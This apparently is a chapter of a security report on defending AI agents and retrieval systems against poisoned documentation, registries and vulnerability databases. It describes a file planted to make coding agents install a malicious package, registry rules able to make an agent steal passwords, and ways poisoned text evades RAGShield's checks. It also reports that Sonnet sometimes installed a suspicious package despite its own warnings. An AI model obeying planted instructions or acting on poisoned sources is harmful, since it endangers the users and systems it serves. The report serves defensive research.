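Outside the laboratory, someone seems to have tried to plant instructions for coding agents. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported finding a file in a customer's Downloads folder with instructions for agents to install a known malicious package, according to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026). The company says it stopped the agent before any of the code ran, but could not work out how the file got there. The file had no known connection to a registry.

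### What open contribution gives the operator

Registries accept outside contributions because their own staff could not keep up with thousands of changing libraries. Upstash calls its selection of files to read a "best effort" and asks library owners to correct it. It also relies on users to report missing or fraudulent documentation. Staff review these reports almost daily and have updated or disabled hundreds of repositories as a result.

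Much of the remaining checking is automatic. AI models write typical questions about each library, answer them from its documentation and grade the answers. In an example from Upstash, the real documentation for Next.js, a tool for building websites, and someone else's copy of it both score 82.2. The score measures how useful the text is, so a copy with one false package added would probably score about as high.

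Upstash therefore added a reputation score based on factors such as the age of the publisher's account and its number of followers, and it lowers the score for copied libraries. This makes it harder for an attacker with a new account to get a cloned library trusted. But an attacker who steals an established maintainer's account also gets its reputation.

Context7's badge for verified libraries has the same limitation. One way for an owner to get it, instantly, is to have a repository with at least 250 GitHub stars. Companies can restrict their agents to libraries that have the badge, but stars reflect a project's popularity and don't show that anyone has checked its installation guide.

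### Comparing the remedies

Context Hub let contributors label their own documents as official. Shmueli wants them to prove that they control the company's domain instead, which would have kept a stranger from publishing Stripe's guide under Stripe's name. This check would not have prevented ContextCrush, where the attacker could own the malicious library, or the problem of unregistered names, which companies had published in their own files. A registry that accepted documents only from verified owners would also lose the volunteers who document libraries whose makers don't take part, so it would lose less by accepting their work and labelling it unofficial.

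When an owner gives up a library on Context7, its settings stay in place and the next owner inherits them. A new owner should therefore read any custom rules before trusting them.

Reviewing dependency changes is a narrower task than reviewing whole documents. A program could list every package name that a contribution adds, and a maintainer would only have to look up those names. Both of Shmueli's guides would have stood out, because each added a package that was not on PyPI and was unknown to the vendor. The registry would need to repeat the check periodically, since a package that exists today may be abandoned next year. The check would not catch rules like those in ContextCrush, which can make an agent steal passwords without naming any package.

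The agent's operator can make a similar check just before installation. Schaller's *slopcheck* is a small program that finds npm installation commands in a file and looks up each package name in the live registry. This catches invented names and unregistered ones, but only until an attacker registers them. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026) describes a package, flagged in July 2026, whose name imitates tools from Clerk, a company that sells sign-in software. The package did nothing except send the installer's username, computer name and folder to an outside server. It may have been a researcher's test, but a program that checked only whether the name existed would have let it through.

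A better check would also look at who published the package and when, whether the library's makers link to it from their own code, and whether it is on a list of known malware. The malware list alone would have been enough to catch the package in the Downloads folder. The check could hold a new package from an unfamiliar publisher until a person approves it.

Awesome Copilot, a collection of instructions for coding agents, includes advice to prefer official vendor documentation for security-sensitive code and to add a verification step. Preferring official documentation would not have helped with Clerk, because the startup's researchers found an unregistered package name in Clerk's own instruction file. A verification step could have helped if a separate program ran it and could block the installation, since Sonnet sometimes added the package despite its own warnings.

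## RAGShield, a proposal to admit only signed documents

To guard against false documents, an operator could refuse any document that lacks its publisher's signature. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes this for government systems that answer questions about taxes, benefits and legal rights. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found only four defences that mainly protect the knowledge base itself, compared with 42 papers on attacks against it.

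Patil has published two versions of RAGShield. The first, from April 2026, combines signatures with checks on new documents, and the second also checks numbers.

### How RAGShield handles a document

When a document arrives, RAGShield checks for an attestation, a signed statement that a named publisher issued exactly this text. It rejects documents that are unsigned, carry a forged signature, or were altered after signing. Patil borrowed the idea from software security, where the SLSA framework uses similar records of how a program was built.

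Each admitted document gets a trust value based on its source. A regulation might have a value of 1.0, and a public comment to an agency might have 0.3. The retriever uses these values to rank passages.

RAGShield also labels text with its level of trust, and an answer drawn from several passages gets the lowest of their labels. An answer that combines a regulation with a public comment is therefore labelled as no more reliable than the comment. This stops a weak source from gaining authority by appearing next to a strong one. The labels don't help if the false text comes from a fully trusted source, because that text is itself labelled as highly trusted.

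The contradiction checks are meant to catch that case by comparing each new document with the texts already in the collection. One check looks for reversals of policy, such as a new page saying that a tax deduction no longer requires documents. Another looks for claims that no other document supports, and a third looks for numbers that differ from the established ones.

### Ranking by similarity and trust

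RAGShield scores each passage with this rule:

score = similarity × trust^α

The operator chooses α, which sets how strongly trust affects the ranking. A forger could copy the wording of a likely question so that the false passage resembles the question more closely than the genuine regulation does.

| Passage | Similarity | Trust | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
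| Genuine regulation | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Forged public comment | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Forgery signed by an insider | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When α is 0, trust has no effect, and the forged comment scores higher than the regulation. When α is 1, the comment scores far lower. The insider's forgery scores higher than the regulation at every setting, because its trust score is 1 and 1 raised to any power is 1.

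The rule can also exclude honest sources. With α at 1, a comment with a trust value of 0.3 cannot score above 0.30, however well it answers the question. If the model reads five passages and five official ones have a similarity above 0.30, it will not see any comments.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured the effect of a similar rule on an agent's memory, a store of past conversations that the agent can search. This rule adds points for trust instead of multiplying by it. When Karunanidhi planted 360 false statements, about 1.2% of the store, through an untrusted channel, the agent's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%. The software's default weight for trust raised accuracy only to 32%, a difference that could easily be chance, and a larger weight raised it to 48%.

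Karunanidhi then removed the false statements and marked the genuine evidence as untrusted. With the larger weight, accuracy fell from 86% to 4% because none of the evidence reached the model. At that weight, even a perfect match from an untrusted source ranked below any trusted text with a similarity above about 0.46. RAGShield's equivalent cutoff in the example above is even stricter, at 0.30. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources instead of lowering their scores, but has not built such a system.

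### Results on 500 Wikipedia passages

Patil tested the first version on 500 Wikipedia passages with 63 attack documents and 200 queries. The table shows the attack success rate in percent. RobustRAG is an earlier defence that gets a separate answer from each retrieved passage and combines the answers, so one false passage can't easily decide the result.

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | Contradiction checks only | Full RAGShield | RobustRAG, re-created |
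|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, no valid signature | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Outsider, forged signature | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text hidden inside a file | 8.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insider, valid signature | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insider who knows how RAGShield works | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Signatures stopped all the outsiders but made no difference against insiders, whose signatures were genuine. The contradiction checks alone stopped every attack, so this test can't show that signatures add anything to them. It also can't show that the ranking rule helps, because the attack success rate stayed at 0% when Patil varied α from 0 to 3, and an α of 0 turns the trust weighting off.

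Patil concludes that RAGShield outperformed RobustRAG against both kinds of insider, but the paper's own results show a 0% attack success rate for both defences. The attacks were also weak. Without any defence, they succeeded on at most 13% of queries, compared with the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported for PoisonedRAG on a much larger collection. Stopping them is therefore limited evidence that RAGShield would stop a better attack.

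RAGShield failed against in-place modification, which also worked against the code graph in *Oracle Poisoning*. The simulated insider changed one number in each of 20 existing passages, such as 1788 to 1789, and the attack succeeded on 17.5% of queries. RAGShield missed the changes because its contradiction checks examined only new documents, and it treated the altered passages as part of the established collection.

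Patil proposes recording a fingerprint of each document and requiring a new attestation for every change. That would catch someone who edits the stored copy without permission to sign, but an insider with that permission could provide the new attestation.

The contradiction checks also depend on the established texts being correct. Patil ran a separate test in which part of the collection was false from the start. The attack success rate stayed at 0% with up to 2% of the documents poisoned, then rose to 5.7% with 5% poisoned and 12.9% with 10%, but was no higher with 20%. An operator who installs RAGShield on an old collection should therefore check the collection first, which could take far longer than setting up the signatures.

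### What the test leaves out

Patil simulated the signatures with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check each signature, so anyone who can check a signature can also forge one. GPO's signatures avoid this by using a separate public key for checking. The simulation shows how RAGShield treats valid and invalid signatures, but not how well agencies would protect their keys or replace stolen ones. Patil acknowledges that the necessary signing system doesn't yet exist for most government documents.

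Patil wrote simplified versions of the rival defences for comparison, so the original programs might have done better or worse. The main test used Wikipedia passages rather than regulations. Legal texts often amend one another, which Wikipedia passages rarely do. Patil estimated the effect on answers by judging what a language model would say in ten scenarios, without running a deployed model from start to finish.

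The paper also gives a mathematical bound on how often attacks can succeed, which assumes that success shrinks in proportion to the share of unsigned documents in the collection. But an attacker who targets one question needs to get false text into only the few passages the model reads for that question. PoisonedRAG's five texts per question usually succeeded, although they made up only about 0.0002% of its smallest collection.

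A single planted document may be enough to change an answer. *ToxicRAG* (2026) tested several attacks with one planted document per question. Its own attack invents a reason the old answer no longer applies and attributes the new one to several supposedly independent authorities. Signed documents can also have an outsized effect. In Patil's test of in-place modification, the insider altered 4% of the passages and succeeded on 17.5% of the queries.

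### Genuine amendments look like attacks

A new rule often contradicts the one it replaces, so a check that flags contradictions with established texts may flag every genuine amendment. The ten scenarios in Patil's paper accidentally illustrate this problem. Each pairs a "correct" answer with a "poisoned" one, but official changes had already made at least three of the "correct" answers outdated when the paper appeared.

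| US tax figure | Listed as correct | Listed as poisoned | Official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deduction, single filer | $15,000 | $15,500 | $15,750 for 2025, $16,100 for 2026 |
| Employee contribution limit, 401(k) pension plan | $23,500 | $24,500 | $24,500 for 2026 |
| Child tax credit | $2,000 | $2,100 | $2,200 for 2025 |

The "poisoned" pension limit is the real one for 2026, according to the IRS's *401(k) limit increases to $24,500 for 2026* (2025). The old limit was right for 2025, but the question doesn't include a year. The "poisoned" standard deduction is wrong for both years, yet it is closer to the 2025 figure than the supposedly correct answer is. KSL's *What to know now about changes to your 2025 taxes* reports the higher child tax credit.

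RAGShield's second version has a calendar of expected updates to help with this. The tax agency usually announces new figures in October or November, so RAGShield treats a change at that time as normal and sends an unexpected one to a person for review. The new pension limit would fit the calendar, since the agency announced it on 13 November 2025.

The standard deduction for 2025 changed outside the usual calendar. Axios' *IRS releases new tax brackets, increases tax deductions* (2025) reports that the IRS originally set it at $15,000. According to the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions*, a law signed on 4 July 2025 then raised it for the same year. When a passage conflicts with the figure that other documents support, the second version of RAGShield replaces it with a trusted passage containing that figure, so the system could have kept giving people the old deduction until someone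 updated its records. An attacker could also time a false change for November, when the calendar would make it look routine.

The reported false-alarm rates don't show how often this would happen. Patil found no false alarms in either version, but tested the second on 100 Wikipedia passages that contained no government figures, so the number check had nothing to examine. A useful test would feed the system several years of real amendments in order and count how many it delayed or replaced.

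### Checking the numbers directly

Patil built the second version because changing a number barely affects checks based on similarity of meaning. In one example, a passage giving a tax deduction as $22,500 and another giving it as $72,500 had a similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means identical, because both are about the same deduction.

The second version extracts each amount and compares it with the same figure in other documents. Patil made 430 attacks from 2,742 passages of real tax publications, including small changes to existing text and figures from the wrong year. RAGShield blocked all of them, while a defence based on similarity missed 82%. This test is much better than the Wikipedia one because it uses official texts and the kind of edit an insider might make.

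The results were weaker when Patil tried to evade the check. Of 139 attempts, 43 succeeded (31%), all by writing the amount in a form the program didn't recognise: in words, in shorthand like "$15.5K", or as a percentage of last year's figure. Patil suggests adding rules for the first two, but the third would require the program to do the arithmetic.

The method also needs another document that states the same figure. In a separate test with three sources per figure, the system detected 83% of false values when all the sources were right and 46% when all were wrong. When two of the three were wrong, it detected 88%, but Patil warns that it may then flag the correct value instead.

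### Defences that judge the content

Some other defences try to recognise a false document from its text. For *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for signs of tampering, compares the retrieved passages with one another, and checks whether they support the model's answer. They tested it on general questions and on an assistant that gives programmers security advice based on 40 rules. The table shows the percentage of poisoned cases it detected.

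| Change to the document | General questions | Security advice |
|---|---|---|
| Added an instruction to the model | 100 | 100 |
| Added a contradictory statement | 53 | 0 |
| Added misleading qualifications | 20 | 0 |
| Replaced a name or number | 0 | 58 |

The program reliably caught commands but missed most of the subtler changes. The 58% in the last row came with many false alarms, since only 29% of the cases it flagged were poisoned. Each test had only 12 to 15 poisoned cases, so the exact rates are uncertain. Giri and colleagues also counted a case as missed if the search never retrieved the altered document, which makes the program look somewhat worse than it was. They conclude that adjusting its settings won't solve the problem, because recognising a replaced fact requires outside knowledge.

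Karunanidhi found the same gap with plainly worded false memories. A screening program that caught 83% of instructions hidden in outside content rejected none of the 360 false statements. One misstated how many music playlists a user had, and nothing in the sentence could have revealed the error.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for contradictions among the retrieved passages and keeps a large group that agree with one another. In simulations it withstood about three malicious documents out of 10, or seven out of 20. But this works only when most of the retrieved passages are independent and correct. If an agent looks up a single official record, there are no other passages to compare it with.

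A content check can also appear to succeed by refusing to answer. The study of UK building regulations tested a program that withheld any answer it couldn't confirm from the cited text. On its own, the program cut the attack success rate from 15.7% to 4.6%, but it refused to answer 72% of the targeted questions. On unattacked questions, the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 15%. In the main experiment, the program never identified a contradiction and only reported that it couldn't confirm the answers.

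### Who issued a text, and whether it is true

A much simpler defence, He's filter, did better in the same experiments. It withheld passages from documents that were not on an approved list. This cut the attack success rate to 2.3% and raised the share of targeted questions answered correctly from 42% to 86%, and the system refused none. The filter worked without checking whether passages were true, because the approved documents were genuine and the attacker's were not on the list.

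This is strong evidence for controlling admission when outsiders can add documents, but it doesn't cover false documents that the curator has approved. Signatures wouldn't catch those either, because a signature shows who issued a text, not whether it is true. If MITRE had signed its CVE records, the fabricated SQLite ones would have had valid signatures, since MITRE published them. A ranking rule like RAGShield's could then have placed those records above Hipp's accurate warning on a public forum.

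Admission control also can't distinguish a genuine new amendment from a fabricated one by its content. For one test, He wrote three false amendment notices, including one that lowered the required height of roof-edge guarding from 1,100 to 1,000 millimetres. All 18 answers gave the false values as replacements for the original requirements. The approved list would have withheld passages from these notices, just as it withheld passages from the genuine amendment that He left off the list.

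He recommends accepting amendments only through an authenticated process and recording each value's source edition and effective date. The system could then require a notice to come from the body responsible for the original rule. That would stop outsiders from inventing amendments without blocking every change to the law, but someone inside that body could still issue a false amendment.

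## Snapshots and logs that outsiders can check

RAGShield's signatures show who issued a document, but they don't let an outsider see what the operator's programs did to it afterwards. With reproducible provenance, outsiders can check that processing because the operator records the sources and every step. Anyone who repeats the steps gets the same knowledge base with the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents.

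### Rebuilding a knowledge base

Suppose a company wants to give its agent a copy of the CVE list. The CVE Program publishes all its records in a public repository, which it updates about every seven minutes, and issues a complete archive at midnight UTC. The company could make a checkable copy as follows:

1. Fetch the archive from the CVE Program itself, not from an aggregator.
2. Record the time of the download and the archive's hash.
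3. Convert the records into passages with a pinned program, meaning an exact version that can't update itself.
4. Build the search index, and record every setting and the encoder that turned the passages into numbers.
5. Publish a signed manifest, a file that lists the hashes of the archive, the program, the passages and the index.
6. Have a second party fetch the same archive and repeat the work on its own computers.
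7. Compare the two sets of hashes.

If an attacker tampered with the import program on the company's server, as the SolarWinds attackers did with a build system, the second party's clean copy would produce a different result. But if the malicious change were already in the pinned version, both parties would get the same wrong result, so somebody still has to read that version's code.

When the results differ, the parties need to find out where the difference arose. OSV, the database that ties flaws to package versions, combines CVE and NVD records and converts their version numbers into points in a project's code history. According to OSV.dev's *Faster, Cleaner CVE Data*, OSV now also keeps the original version numbers. Someone who finds a wrong version range can then tell whether the source or the conversion introduced the error.

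### Where exact copies are hard

The lists of numbers that represent text are harder to reproduce exactly on a second computer than the text itself. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, ran three encoders five times in each of eight configurations. Every repeat gave identical numbers, even with settings that put speed ahead of repeatability. Switching to a less precise number format changed the numbers very slightly, which is enough to change a hash. All the tests ran on one computing cluster, so a second party with different chips might not get an exact match.

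They also built several kinds of index five times from stored numbers. With the random settings fixed, every search returned the same documents in the same order. They didn't compare the index files, which could still have had different hashes.

The choice of encoder mattered far more. For the same query, two encoders had only 43–54% of their top 50 documents in common, so a manifest has to name the exact encoder. Naming it may not be enough if another company runs the encoder, because that company can change or withdraw the model.

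Adding documents also changes search results. When Wang and colleagues added about 1,980 documents to a collection of 7,920, roughly 20% of the old top-50 results dropped out. This is about the expected share, since the new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection. An investigator can therefore repeat an agent's old search only on the snapshot the agent used.

A practical compromise is to require an exact match for the passages and a close match for a sample of the encoder's numbers. This doesn't work when a language model writes part of the knowledge base, as in LightRAG, because the model's wording may differ on each run. The operator then has to store the model's text and have someone check it against the original documents.

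### Tools from software distribution

The reproducible builds movement has spent more than a decade removing accidental differences between copies of the same program. Typical causes are a build time written into the file or a list of files in no fixed order. An import program for a knowledge base can have the same problems, and the same remedies work. It can sort the records and use the source archive's date instead of the current time.

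SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for signed build records. The build service writes a record that names the source code, the build process and the hash of the finished program. At the stricter levels, build steps can't access the signing key. An import service could sign similar records for an index, and the agent's software could refuse any index without a valid one. This would block hand-edited indexes. It wouldn't stop attackers who took over the import service itself, as the Trivy attackers did with that project's release automation, because the service would sign a valid record for their version.

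Neither tool shows that a file is the newest one. An attacker who controls a download server could keep supplying last month's genuine CVE list, and the agent would never learn about this month's flaws. The Update Framework (TUF) guards against this with four kinds of signed file:

- The root file lists the publisher's keys and how many signatures each kind of file needs.
- The targets file lists the size and hash of every data file.
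- The snapshot file lists the current version of each targets file.
- The timestamp file names the newest snapshot and expires soon, often within a day.

The reader's software rejects an expired timestamp or a version older than one it has already seen. If timestamps expire after one day, an attacker could hide new records for about a day before the software raised an error. The publisher can keep the root and targets keys offline, so someone who breaks into the server and steals the timestamp key still can't sign a false data file.

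### A log proof for 300,000 records

A transparency log is a public list that its publisher can add to but can't secretly change. Web browsers already rely on such logs to reveal falsely issued website certificates.

The publisher combines the log's hashes in pairs. With four records, the publisher hashes each record, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results into a single root. To prove that the third record is in the log, the publisher supplies the hash of the fourth record and the combined hash of the first two. The reader hashes the third record, combines that hash with the two supplied hashes, and checks that the result equals the signed root.

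Every extra round of pairing doubles the number of records the log can hold. Eighteen rounds allow 262,144 records, which is too few for 300,000, and 19 rounds allow 524,288. A proof for one record therefore needs at most 19 hashes of 32 bytes each:

19 × 32 = 608 bytes

Doubling the list to 600,000 records would add only one more hash. If an attacker changed a digit in the record, the reader's calculation would give a different root, and no existing computer could find other hashes that would produce the correct root.

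The publisher can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. To correct a record, it has to add a new version and leave the old one visible. The publisher could still try to show one log to a victim and another to everyone else. To prevent this, outside witnesses sign the roots they have seen, and the reader's software accepts only roots with enough witness signatures.

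The 608-byte proof doesn't show that the record is the latest version. An attacker could supply a genuine January version of a record that the publisher corrected in March, so the agent's software also has to look for later entries under the same CVE number.

### What vulnerability databases already have

The CVE list's public history is in Git, a program that tracks changes to files. Each saved change, or commit, has a fingerprint that depends on the files and on the commit before it. Coopersmith linked to the commit in which MITRE rejected the fake SQLite records, and anyone can open it to compare the text before and after the rejection.

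Unlike a transparency log with witnesses, a Git repository lets its owner replace the history, and only people who kept an earlier copy or fingerprint would notice. An operator should therefore save the commit's fingerprint with every snapshot.

Software makers could watch this history for records about their own products. Hipp began receiving emails about the fake SQLite records on 29 July, two days after MITRE published the first one. A program could have alerted him within minutes, but it would have had to search the descriptions, because some of the records had "n/a" instead of a product name.

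The dates inside CVE records do not reliably show what has changed. In September 2024 the CVE Program corrected wrong dates in about 27,000 records, and in February 2026 it changed many more. The program publishes a summary of recent changes that normally covers 30 days, but it covered only 15 during the February work. An operator who relied on the summary and updated once a month could have missed changes that were still visible in Git.

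Some software makers and government agencies sign their own advisories. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a machine-readable format for security advisories. OASIS, which develops CSAF, announced in May 2025 that it had been approved as an international standard (OASIS, 2025). A draft of the next version went out for public review in March 2026 (OASIS, 2026).

CSAF requires signatures only from publishers in its highest category, "trusted provider". These publishers supply a hash and a signature with each advisory, and the reader's software must check both before using the advisory. An aggregator can sign its own copy of an unsigned advisory, but this shows only that the text hasn't changed since the aggregator downloaded it. An operator therefore has to check whose signature it is. Each signature covers a single advisory, so valid signatures can't show whether a mirror has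 left out another one.

### The 2025 guidance on AI data

US security agencies and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK recommended several of these measures in May 2025. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) advises keeping a signed, append-only record of data changes, having each editor sign their revisions, and checking hashes on every download. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and infrastructure operators to review the guidance. Most of the detailed advice is about training data, but these measures work just as well for data that an agent looks up.

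The guidance also describes an attack that exploits the timing of snapshots. Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before one, leaving volunteers no time to remove them. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

The midnight CVE archive could have the same weakness. Someone with a stolen CNA login could change a record at 23:45 and restore it at 00:15. Anyone who checked the live list the next morning would see nothing wrong, but the archive stays the same for 24 hours, so every operator who downloaded it would have the false version. Operators who also applied the hourly updates would get the corrected record much sooner.

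The agencies suggest that publishers randomise the order of their snapshots or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them. They acknowledge that both measures depend on curators who can recognise a malicious edit. A freeze would also be awkward for the CVE list because the review would delay real warnings.

### Proving that a search was honest

An operator who rents a search service may have no copy of the collection to rebuild. The service could search less thoroughly to save money, use an old snapshot or rank some results lower, and the operator would see only a list of passages. Several systems from 2026 use zero-knowledge proofs to prevent this. The service publishes a fingerprint of its index in advance and proves that the results came from running the agreed search on that index, without revealing the rest of the collection.

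*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) and *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) measured the overhead on standard collections. Accuracy here is the share of searches that return the closest match.

| System | Collection | Accuracy | Time to make a proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3DB, faster setting | 1 million items, 128 numbers each | 45% | 6 seconds | Milliseconds |
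| V3DB, more accurate setting | The same | 50% | 29 seconds | Milliseconds |
| Atlas | The same | Over 90% | 0.8 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Atlas | 100 million items, 128 numbers each | Over 90% | 2 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| Atlas | 1 million items, 960 numbers each | Over 90% | 37 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

Atlas handles large collections well but slows down when each item is a long list of numbers, which text encoders often produce. In a complete question-answering system, its most accurate setting took 13.3 seconds per search, so an agent that made 20 searches would need almost four and a half minutes of proofs. Shortening each item to 128 numbers cut the time to 4.3 seconds per search but made the answers noticeably worse. V3DB makes a proof only when the customer asks for one, which may suit agents better because an operator could audit a small sample of searches.

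Preparing the index also takes time. Avramov and colleagues report 9.6 seconds of work on a powerful graphics processor for each column of a table with a million rows. Items of 128 numbers need 129 columns, which would take about 20 minutes. A list like the CVE Program's is updated every seven minutes, so the service couldn't prepare a new index for each update and would have to work from hourly or daily snapshots.

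These proofs start from the index whose fingerprint the service has published, and Avramov and colleagues leave open whether that index is well built. Their search follows links from item to item, so a dishonest service could include a document but leave out every link to it, then correctly prove that the search didn't find it. Qiu and colleagues' proofs don't establish which snapshot is current, which they leave to signed bulletins or transparency logs.

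*TrustRAG* (2026), unrelated to the filtering defence of the same name, also covers the ranking of sources. It ranks documents partly by credibility scores recorded on blockchains and gives the customer a certificate that anyone can recheck. A committee assigns the scores, so rechecking the certificate can't expose a wrong score.

Most of this is unnecessary for public laws or CVE records. Outsiders can rebuild the index, and an agent that fetches a record by its number needs only the 608-byte log proof.

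### Waiting before using a record

MITRE took almost four days to withdraw CVE-2026-51302 and rejected the rest of the fake batch at about the same time. A seven-day hold on new records would have kept all of them from an agent if the software had held each record separately and checked the live version before releasing it. The more obvious method, giving the agent a week-old copy of the list, would only have delayed the exposure by a week. The agent would have received CVE-2026-51302 on 3 August and kept it until 7 August.

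The hold should run from the time the operator first saw the record, because the dates inside records can change.

A hold also delays real warnings. At the 2025 rate of 48,171 new records a year, a seven-day hold would keep about 920 records from the agent at any time, or about 1,350 at the rate forecast for 2026. The hold could also take up half of the two weeks that US civilian agencies get to fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

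Exempting flaws with confirmed attacks would avoid the worst delays. CVE records have a section for data from CISA, including whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The operator's software could release a record as soon as the flaw appears in that catalogue. Other data from CISA must not trigger a release, because it includes severity scores, and CISA apparently gave CVE-2026-51302 a 9.8.

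This exemption doesn't protect the first victims, because CISA needs evidence of an attack before it lists a flaw. The operator could also release a record once the software's maker has confirmed the flaw in its own signed advisory. Berger's warning signs of a fake record include no confirmation from the maker and no link to a code change.

Many operators would do better to let the agent read new records but limit what it can do with them. It could alert a person or check whether the named function exists, but not change any code. Edits that make a product look safer, such as removing a version from the affected list, can wait longer, because the delay usually leads only to unnecessary caution. If the CVE Program rejects a record, the agent should immediately stop making repairs based on it. But if the affected program is installed, a person should review the case before anyone dismisses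 the warning, since MITRE may have mistakenly rejected a record of a real LibRaw flaw.

### What each measure can catch

| Measure | Effect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash check on download | Prevents the use of a file altered on the way | False content from the issuer |
| Signed build record | Prevents the use of an index made outside the approved process | An attacker who controls that process |
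| Rebuild by a second party | Exposes a compromised import program or an entry added by hand | False sources and faults in code that both parties use |
| TUF | Prevents the use of substituted files and limits the use of stale ones | False records that the publisher signs |
| Transparency log | Exposes secret edits and different versions for different readers | False records published openly |
| Proof of search | Prevents skipped or reordered results from passing as genuine | False records and a badly built index |
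| Seven-day hold | Prevents the use of new records withdrawn within a week | Anything that takes longer to discover |

An attacker who used a stolen CNA login to openly publish one wrong version number would get past every measure except, perhaps, the hold. The XZ Utils backdoor took 33 days to discover, and a false version number could easily go unnoticed for longer. The log would at least record when the number changed and which organisation's account changed it.

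### Recalling past decisions

When a curator withdraws a record, the operator needs to find out what its agents did because of that record. Security teams already do something similar with tickets. In *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite*, Nair (2026) linked a Fedora ticket to the number of one of the fake SQLite records, so anyone reviewing that record can find the ticket and see that the packagers closed it as not a bug.

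An agent may make hundreds of decisions without opening a ticket, so its software has to keep a log. For each decision, the log should include the number and hash of every record the agent read, the snapshot, the time and the action taken. The operator must keep the snapshots too. The NSA guidance recommends storing changed data as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one.

Suppose an agent had changed some code because of CVE-2026-51302. When MITRE rejected the record on 31 July, the operator's software would detect the rejection and search the log for the CVE number. The operator could then repeat each decision that had used the record, this time without it. Someone would have to reverse or review the code change only if the result was different.

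The agent might have read about the flaw in Red Hat's database or the Dutch advisory instead of the CVE list, so the log should include the CVE number whatever the source. The recall also has to cover anything the agent saved for later, such as the standing instructions that Anthropic's Opus model edited in Shmueli's tests. If the curator corrected a record without withdrawing it, the old hash would identify the decisions based on the earlier version.

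The log should also include searches that found nothing. Suppose an agent approved a program because it found no valid record of a flaw, and the curator later restored a record it had rejected by mistake. The operator couldn't find that approval by searching the log for the record's number, and would have to search for the program's name instead.

The operator should keep these logs for years. Some eCFR errors lasted more than a year before editors corrected them, and an operator who deleted logs after 90 days could no longer find most of the decisions those errors affected.
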